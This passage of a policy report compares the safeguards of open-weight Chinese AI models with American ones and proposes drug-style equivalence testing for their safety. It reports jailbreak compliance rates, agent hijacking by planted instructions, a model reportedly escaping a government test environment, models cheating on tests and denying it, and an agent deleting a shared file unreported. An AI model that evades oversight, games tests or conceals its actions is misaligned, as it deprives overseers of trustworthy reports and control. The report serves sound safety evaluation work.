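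Of all the alternatives, repairing software flaws would do the most to reduce the risk from the $50 million developer's model. A repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who made the attacker's model or where its weights came from. A release condition in one country doesn't give the same protection, because people can download weights published in another. But software repairs don't protect against biological weapons or bad medical advice, and a small hospital may take years to replace its old equipment.

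Defenders also need time, and most of the time they have falls between the leader's first demonstration of a capability and the release of the first follower without safeguards. In cybersecurity, that gap has recently been about five months. Holding a follower back for three months would give defenders three more months, provided nobody else released a similar model first.

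## Whether followers that match capabilities also match safeguards

Holding back a follower does the most good when it would otherwise be released with weaker safeguards than the model it matches. To find out whether followers usually have weaker safeguards, testers need to compare two models of about equal ability and give both the same dangerous requests, with each set up the way people actually use it. Since September 2025, government institutes, companies and nonprofits have published results on at least six Chinese followers, but few of their tests meet both conditions.

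### DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the first official comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). One test used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

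CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

These gaps are large, but the models were not equally capable. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in 2025, but we can't infer much from them about followers that have caught up.

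In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI models, tested a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but complied 98% to 100% of the time under three different jailbreaks. The quickest jailbreak took an attacker about 15 minutes. That jailbreak had been public since the previous version of the model, so DeepSeek either had not tried to fix the weakness or had failed. V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

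FAR.AI used DeepSeek's online service, so the result reflects any filters running there as well as the model's training. But Struppek and colleagues did not run the same attacks on an American model, so they can't say how much weaker V4-Pro's safeguards are.

American safeguards can fail too. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and got past all the safeguards that operate while the model is in use, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The clearest difference between the two cases is in the developers' safety processes. OpenAI let outsiders attack its model and fixed the weakness they found before release, whereas DeepSeek released V4-Pro with a weakness that anyone could have looked up.

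### GLM-5.2

The most thorough official comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, three weeks after the model's release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

These judgements rest on a statistical method that psychologists developed for marking examinations. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

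p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the overall abilities from the results of 35 models on 15 sets of tests. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

A single ability score can hide uneven performance. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

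GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven too. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests CAISI gave it, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that required turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, although each task could run to 300 steps. Attackers who don't reveal a malicious purpose may therefore not need a jailbreak.

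This probably explains why SaferAI found that the same model refused no offensive cyber tasks. How well guarded GLM-5.2 looks depends heavily on how the tester words the task.

GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra answers may have been useless to an attacker.

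GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI tested it with 31 public attacks that used emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make it carry out four malicious tasks. None succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

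Commercial incentives may explain part of this pattern. A hijacked agent harms the customer using it, so a developer that wants business customers has good reason to prevent hijacking. Refusing to help with a biological weapon mainly protects people who aren't choosing which model to buy. If so, followers will tend to catch up first on the safeguards that customers want, and a legal duty would matter most for the safeguards that customers don't demand.

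CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as anyone who downloads the model can, but tested the American models' safeguards through their online services, with the filters on. That is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it can't show how much of the gap in biology comes from the models' training and how much from the filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might have behaved differently.

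### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well behind the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

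Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their filters off and did not compare safeguards. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3 was poorly guarded against this use, but not how its safeguards compared with those of its rivals. It was also preliminary, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

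The assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on the Chrome tasks, while CAISI's own report from the same month gives 21.4%. These two official measurements of the same model differ by more than the two-point equivalence margin used in the earlier examples.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to its reference model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test, which required taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on that test.

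Anthropic's main safeguard for Mythos Preview was withholding it from the public, which a developer can't do if it publishes its model's weights. A strict duty to match the reference model's safeguards would have required Z.ai to restrict GLM-5.3 similarly, at least until defenders no longer needed a head start.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

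Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
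|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Without the data removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. Removing the data cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That doubled the share of tasks the model couldn't solve, from 9.5% to 19%, but it would barely hinder an attacker with several flaws to choose from. The effect was probably small because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

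Comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it is a good way to judge a safeguard, and Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same comparison. Leaving knowledge out of a model also has an advantage over training it to refuse, because a cleverly worded prompt can't restore the missing knowledge.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights shouldn't push the limits of cyber capability and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This marginal-risk argument uses the wrong baseline, because those closed models have filters. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score is better support for Moonshot, because if that model is equally easy to misuse, attackers already had an open model that was slightly better at this task.

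In outside tests of K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under a jailbreak, it complied with up to 99.4% (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results behind AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks:

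| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, starting inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| A harder version, starting outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each successful attack from outside cost Kimi's user about $42. Real attacks would be harder, because the networks had no human defenders and nothing happened when a model set off alarms. Faisal notes that with so few attempts, modest differences between the two models could have gone undetected.

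Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of these tasks, although it had refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. Both models refuse open requests for criminal help but carry out attacks when the task is presented as technical work. Refusing all such work would be a mistake, since companies hire people to attack their own networks to find weak points. The developer of a closed model can check who is asking and give only trusted customers full access, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

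AISI's test shows that a model can go through this kind of data removal and still attack networks about as well as Mythos 5. It doesn't show whether Moonshot's data removal worked, because it didn't cover writing attacks for particular software flaws, the skill Moonshot measured.

### Cheating and other misconduct

Followers do not clearly behave worse when nobody is trying to misuse them. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. It also mentioned similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Cheating is common among leading models too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI caught all five models it examined in July breaking the rules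 of its cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned.

The safety company Gray Swan has since compared 20 models in more detail. Its test measures reward hacking, or getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the job. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

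The results include these rates of cheating:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models from large American companies, did even worse.

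### Whether being a follower is the cause

Besides being followers, the models in these tests all have open weights, come from China, and were made by developers with less computing power than the leading American companies. Any of these traits could explain weak safeguards, and the tests can't separate their effects. Doing so would require testing a closed follower or an open-weight model from a leading company.

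CAISI's 2025 tests included one open-weight model from a leading company, OpenAI's gpt-oss. But CAISI's announcement gives only a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how well gpt-oss itself resisted jailbreaking.

Gray Swan's results suggest that open weights matter even when the developer is American. In a public contest in November 2026, people tried to get 24 models to misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest, with 0.3%.

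The developer's own effort matters too, since safeguards differ considerably even among leading companies. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeds 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates are 6.2% and 2.9%. Google has ample money and computing power, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain its higher rates.

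Followers' safeguards are weaker most likely because of choices their developers make. Publishing the weights lets users run the model without filters, and a company trying to catch up cheaply has reason to skip safety work that customers won't pay for. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that a follower can do fairly well when its developer makes the effort, or at least that weak protection isn't inevitable.

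This is a reason for regulators to test followers, but a poor reason to test only them. A rule that applied only to followers could subject a careful company to review while exempting a careless one that reached the capability first.

### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation could still be part of the cause. If the teacher's answers include refusals, the student can learn to refuse. But a developer that wants a model that programs well collects answers to programming questions, and has good reason to discard refusals as failed attempts.

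Experiments suggest that training of this kind can also weaken refusals the student already had. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained models such as Meta's Llama 2 further on ordinary, harmless examples, and the models became more willing to answer dangerous requests. In 2025 Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues similarly found that distillation had made models less safe. The models DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers were less safe than the ones it had started with. R1 itself had weak safeguards, though, so a teacher with stronger ones might do less damage.

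Other traits can pass to a student model in ways that are hard to see. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They made a teacher model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from teachers that had them, even after the researchers removed suspicious numbers.

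This effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student started from different base models. If a Chinese developer distilled Claude into a model it had built from scratch, that model therefore probably would not acquire Claude's character, good or bad, in this hidden way. It could still copy behaviour that is visible in Claude's answers.

The effect is more relevant when a company distils its own models, as Google does for the Gemini Flash series. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats at a high rate, but showing that distillation is the cause would require knowing how often its teacher cheats and ruling out other differences between the two models, such as size.

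### How testers' choices affect the gap

Two models can look similar or very different depending on whether they are tested with their safety filters on. Suppose each model's training leads it to refuse 60 of 100 dangerous requests, and one model also has a filter that stops 90% of the rest. Both models answer 40 requests with the filter off, but the filtered model answers only 4 with it on. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the one with the filter on measures what the public is exposed to.

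The government tests differ in exactly this way, and also in how closely the models matched:

| Follower | Match with the American models tested | Safeguards compared? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Well behind | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity | Yes, with American filters on |
| Kimi K3 | Well behind | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks | No, with Mythos 5's safeguards off |

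Only the GLM-5.2 assessment compares safeguards between models of similar ability, and their abilities are similar only in cybersecurity. CAISI included Opus 4.6 in its safeguard tests but not GPT-5.2, the model closest to GLM-5.2 in overall ability. There is no such comparison for K3.1 Pro, the follower that came closest to a recent leading model in an official test.

National interests may influence what the testers look for. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, covers the model's abilities and how far its answers agree with Chinese Communist Party positions. They agreed with about 26% of these positions in Chinese and 7% in English.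 The evaluation didn't report whether the model refused dangerous requests. Political bias may matter to customers, but a regulator checking whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks needs evidence about those refusals.

Companies have interests too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Moonshot tested its own data removal.

There are good reasons not to dismiss the results as propaganda. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 performed well against hijacking, which it could have played down if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models. Britain's AISI, which took part in the Kimi K3 tests, has also published damaging findings about an American model, Claude Mythos 5. FAR.AI and SaferAI, which are independent of both governments, also found weak safeguards in Chinese followers.

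National bias is therefore unlikely to explain why GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all carried out simulated cyberattacks without refusing. It could more easily affect how large the gap with American models looks, because testers choose which American models to compare and whether to leave their filters on.

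## How an equivalence margin could be set and tested

Testers have less room to influence a comparison if they must settle its details before they see any results. They would have to state which versions of the two models they will compare, how many requests they will send, and the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. The FDA has recommended equivalence tests of this kind for generic drugs since 1992, and several papers from 2026 apply the same statistics to language models.

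### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two things are the same and look for strong evidence that they differ. If they find none, the two may be alike, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns engineers that such a result is not evidence of equivalence.

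In AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the small company network and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well, runs from roughly 25 percentage points in Mythos 5's favour to more than 40 in Kimi's. The two models may be equally good at this attack, or one may be far better.

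A regulator that accepted "no significant difference" would reward developers for running small tests, which can miss real differences. In a very large test, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own processing, used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen.

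An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two models differ in safety by at least the margin, and the developer has to provide evidence that they don't. A small test is harder for the developer to pass because its results leave more uncertainty about the size of the difference.

### The test for generic drugs

The maker of a generic drug compares blood levels by dividing its product's average by the reference product's. Under FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the 90% confidence interval for this ratio must lie entirely between 80.00% and 125.00% for both total exposure and peak concentration.

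The averages are geometric means, so the calculation uses logarithms. On that scale the two limits are equally far from 100%, because 80% is 1/1.25. If r is the estimated ratio and SE is the standard error of its logarithm, the interval is

exp(ln r ± t × SE)

where t is 1.717 for a study in which 24 volunteers take both products. Here are two invented generics:

| | Estimated ratio | SE | 90% confidence interval | Result |
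|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic A | 92% | 0.03 | 87.4% to 96.9% | Pass |
| Generic B | 110% | 0.09 | 94.3% to 128.4% | Fail |

Generic A's interval excludes 100%, so its study found a significant difference from the reference product, but A still passes. Generic B fails even though its study found no significant difference. A larger study might show that B is equivalent, but B's maker would have to send the FDA the failed study too.

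The limits don't allow a generic to be 20% weaker than the original, though people sometimes read them that way. The whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, so the estimated ratio has to be much closer to 100%. With generic B's precision, only an estimated ratio between 93.4% and 107.1% would pass.

Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) traces it to work by Westlake and Schuirmann in the 1980s. The first test checks whether the true ratio is above 80%, and the second checks whether it is below 125%. The generic has to pass both. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a product exactly at its limit. The overall chance of wrongly passing a product stays at 5%, because no product can be both too weak and too strong. Checking a 90% interval gives the same answer, since it leaves out 5% at each end.

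The limits reflect a clinical judgement that products outside them should not be on the market, according to FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that the agency finalised in May 2026.

### How a drug's proven effect sets a margin

A follower should not fail for giving fewer harmful answers than its reference model. The suitable test is therefore non-inferiority, which checks only whether the follower is worse by more than the margin.

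Drug companies use non-inferiority trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with an established one and try to show that it isn't less effective by more than a set margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose that margin. It expressly makes no recommendations about using these trials to judge a drug's safety, so an AI regulator could borrow the method but couldn't claim that the FDA endorses it for judging safety.

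The guidance works through the case of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The established drug was streptokinase.

1. The FDA pooled the earlier trials of streptokinase against placebo. The drug had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points.
2. It took the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, as the effect it could rely on. The guidance calls this M1.
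3. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit. Half of 2.1 is 1.05 points, which became the margin, M2.
4. The new trial then had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The margin can never exceed M1, because a drug that lost more than the whole effect of streptokinase might be no better than a placebo. M2 is a matter of clinical judgement.

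A drug can pass such a test even when the trial shows that it is worse. Reteplase would have passed if the confidence interval for the extra deaths had run from 0.2 to 0.9 points, although that result would have shown that it saved fewer lives. The FDA says a successful trial of this kind will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent". A certificate for a follower should likewise avoid the phrase "as safe as" and state the margin instead, for example "no more than two points worse on these requests".

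### A margin for language models

For an AI model, the counterpart of a drug's effect is the amount by which safeguards reduce harmful answers. When a drug trial has no placebo group, the FDA has to assume that the old drug still works as well as it once did. AI testers can measure the effect of safeguards more directly, because they can run the reference model in a laboratory with its safeguards off without harming anyone.

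Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 60% of test requests without safeguards and 8% with them. The safeguards lower the rate by 52 percentage points, or about 50 on a cautious estimate from 2,500 requests. If a follower had to keep only half of that benefit, it could give harmful answers to 33% of the requests, which few people would call equivalent. Streptokinase saved about two patients in a hundred, so half its effect was a small margin. Good safeguards have a much larger effect, so a regulator would have to require followers to keep nearly all of it. Allowing a loss of 4% of the 50 points would give a margin of two points.

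Borrowing the upper limit for generics leads to the same place in this case, since 125% of 8% is 10%. With a safer or more dangerous reference model, the two rules come apart:

| Reference model's rate | Highest rate under a 125% limit | Highest rate under a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 42% |

A fixed margin would let the follower of a very safe model be six times as bad, while a ratio is too generous when the reference model is poor. A regulator could apply whichever limit is lower, but showing that the follower's rate is below 0.5% when the reference model's is 0.4% would take about 84,000 requests per model.

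An advantage of ratios is that they can stay constant when the test requests get harder. If new requests double the rates at which both models fail to refuse, from 8% and 10% to 16% and 20%, the difference also doubles, but the ratio stays at 125%. The FDA makes a similar point about trials in populations with different background risks.

The ratio has to compare rates of harmful answers. If a reference model answers 8% of prompts harmfully and 92% safely, and the regulator applied the 80% limit to safe answers, a follower would need to answer only 73.6% of prompts safely and could answer the other 26.4% harmfully.

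Researchers have not settled on a margin. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a margin of two points in either direction for safety scores. *SafeStart* (2026) allows a three-point increase in harmful answers when a model runs with fewer of its internal components. *NOLLI* (2026) allows a ten-point difference between a model's scores on English and Korean puzzles. Four of its models did measurably better in one language, by up to 4.8 points, and the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be far too wide for a test of whether models help with a biological weapon.

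The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. *PRISM* (2026) reports that five comparisons fell within a seven-point margin, but notes that a reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were in and that nobody had shown a seven-point difference to be negligible.

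One way around the problem is to report the smallest margin the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. If a follower gave harmful answers to 5.2% of 2,500 requests and its reference model to 5.0%, the smallest margin it could pass would be about 1.4 points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) also provides new statistical theory for margins chosen after seeing the data. Publishing the smallest margin is useful, but a developer that wants to release a model needs to know the limit beforehand.

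*How to Do Statistical Evaluations* recommends basing the margin on a practical consequence instead of picking a round number. For a follower, that means estimating the extra harm. If people intent on harm send a model 100,000 requests a year, a margin of two percentage points would allow 2,000 more harmful answers. Somebody then has to decide whether that is tolerable. Applying the phrase "negligible margin of error" in the European Union's code of practice requires the same judgement.

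### How many requests a test needs

Let p_F and p_R be the true rates of harmful answers from the follower and the reference model, and M the margin. If the tester sends each model its own set of independent requests, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_F(1 − p_F) + p_R(1 − p_R)] / (M − p_F + p_R)²

The first constant, z₁, depends on how often the regulator is willing to pass a follower that is exactly M worse. For 2.5% it is 1.96. The second depends on power, the chance that an acceptable follower passes. For 90% it is 1.28. If both models have a true rate of 5% and the margin is two points,

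n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.02² ≈ 2,500

A margin of one point would take about 10,000 requests per model, and a margin of five points about 400.

With 2,500 requests per model and a reference rate of 5%, followers would have these chances of passing:

| Follower's true rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 6% | 34% |
| 7% | 2.5% |

A follower that is one point worse is within the margin but would fail the test about two times in three. Its developer would need about 10,900 requests per model for a 90% chance of passing. In practice, a developer that wants to be confident of passing has to make its model at least about as safe as the reference model, which would also slow predicate creep.

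Most existing tests are much smaller. CAISI, for instance, used 30 malicious cyber requests to test GLM-5.2's refusals. A model that gave no harmful answers in 30 independent trials could still have a true harmful-answer rate of nearly 10%. If that rate is p, the chance of no harmful answers is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 9.5%. Gringras calculates that a test with 500 cases per group and a starting safety score of 90% would reliably detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more. That study reached roughly 2,500 cases for most models in each set-up by combining four benchmarks.

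A test can use fewer requests if it sends the same ones to both models. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so two models often fail on the same ones, and those shared failures cancel out in the difference between their failure rates. If half of each model's harmful answers are to requests that the other model also fails on, the test needs about 1,300 requests instead of 2,500. *SafeStart* uses this kind of paired comparison.

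Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes an impractical number of test requests. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million. Comparing two models takes even more trials. If both models cause some serious harm once in 10,000 uses, ruling out that the follower causes it twice as often would take about 210,000 trials per model. Nobody will run that many if each trial requires an agent to work for several hours.

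### Requests that resemble each other

The calculation assumes that every request is an independent piece of evidence. Testers often reach a large number by rewording a smaller set, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. If each original request has m versions, and ρ measures how strongly the answers within a group agree, from 0 to 1, the number needed grows by a factor of

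1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and rewords each into 25 versions, making 2,500 prompts. With ρ at 0.5, the factor is 13, so the prompts provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones. A tester that ignored this would report a confidence interval that is far too narrow and could pass a follower on very little evidence.

The remedy is to treat each group as a unit in the analysis. To do this, Gringras resamples whole cases, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* resamples pairs of related items. The tester then needs more groups, and extra rewordings help little.

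### Choosing what to count

A single safety score can let a follower make up for a grave weakness with a trivial strength. Suppose 90% of the test requests are about medicine and 10% about biological weapons:

| | Harmful medical answers | Harmful weapons answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 2% | 9.2% |
| Follower | 8% | 12% | 8.4% |

The follower has the better combined score, although it helps with biological weapons six times as often as the model it matches. A tester could give weapons more weight, but then the weights would determine the result, and there is no agreed way to set them.

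Gringras found another reason to avoid a single score. The study tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the handling of safe and unsafe requests. It estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too uncertain to base a release decision on.

It is better to set a margin for each danger and require the follower to pass every test. Using several tests doesn't make a wrong approval more likely, because a follower that is too dangerous in one respect must still pass the test for that danger. But it does make a wrong rejection more likely. If an equally safe follower has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all three is 73%. Raising that to 90% takes about 3,400 requests per danger instead of 2,500.

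When researchers want to announce each result separately, however, every extra test adds to the risk of a false claim. *PRISM* made five claims of equivalence, so it allowed each a 1% error rate instead of 5%.

Testers also need to count useful answers that a model withholds. *IatroBench* (2026) scores medical advice for harm done by what a model says and by what it leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions. A follower could match a reference model's record on harmful answers simply by refusing more requests, including legitimate ones. The commercial models refused such a request when Hugging Face asked for help with its breach. A second margin, for refusals of legitimate requests, would discourage followers from matching the record this way.

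### What averages hide

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeat and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%. The exam overstates how often models fail in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that some model had already got wrong. But it shows that a high average can hide unreliable behaviour.

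Unreliability matters more for safety, because an attacker can keep asking. Imagine two models that each give harmful answers 5% of the time:

- The first always answers 5 particular requests out of 100 and always refuses the rest.
- The second might answer any of the 100, with a 5% chance on each try.

An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 20 times has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once with the first model. With the second, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tries are independent. An equivalence test based on averages would not detect this difference.

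For drugs where a small change in dose can be life-threatening, the FDA recommends a study in which volunteers take both the generic and the brand-name drug twice. The generic's maker can then compare the drugs' average levels in the blood and how much those levels vary within the same person. A similar test for AI models would repeat each request, say, ten times and count the requests that get at least one harmful answer.

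### Attackers, settings and tools

Testing a model against a fixed list of jailbreaks measures its protection only against those attacks, but real attackers invent new ones for the model they are targeting. CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 showed that a model can withstand every public attack and still fail against attacks designed for it.

A fair comparison gives attackers the same time, money and access for both models. It also needs one set of requests for finding an attack and another for measuring its success. CAISI used one set of examples to pick the best public hijacking attack against each model and another to measure how often it worked, so that an attack that did well on the first set by chance would not distort the result. The outcome still depends on the attackers' skill, and a test with a fixed budget doesn't show what attackers with a larger one could do.

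Test settings can change the result by more than the margin. In Gringras's tests, turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, though part of that change came from marking the answers differently. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best in the multiple-choice format and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended one. A follower might therefore pass or fail because of the question format, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

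Software built around a model can have similar effects. Gringras compared models used directly with the same models inside three kinds of agent software. On average, two of the three changed the safety score by less than the two-point margin. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, reduced the score by 7.3 points, largely because splitting the questions removed their answer options. Its effect varied widely between models, making Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions 16.8 points worse and that of Meta's Llama 4 18.8 points better. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

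Equivalent safety in a chat window is weak evidence of equivalent safety when the models act as agents that can run programs. A regulator would have to name the settings and tools it cares about, test each of them, and ask for a new test when the developer adds a tool that makes new kinds of harm possible.

### Whether the test could have found a difference

Two models can look equivalent because the test is too weak to detect a difference between them. FDA regulations describe the same problem in drug trials, where similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference if one exists.

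Careless work in a non-inferiority trial tends to hide the difference between the drugs, so a poor drug may pass. For example, patients who skip their pills make the two groups more alike. In a trial meant to show that a drug beats a placebo, careless work usually makes the trial fail.

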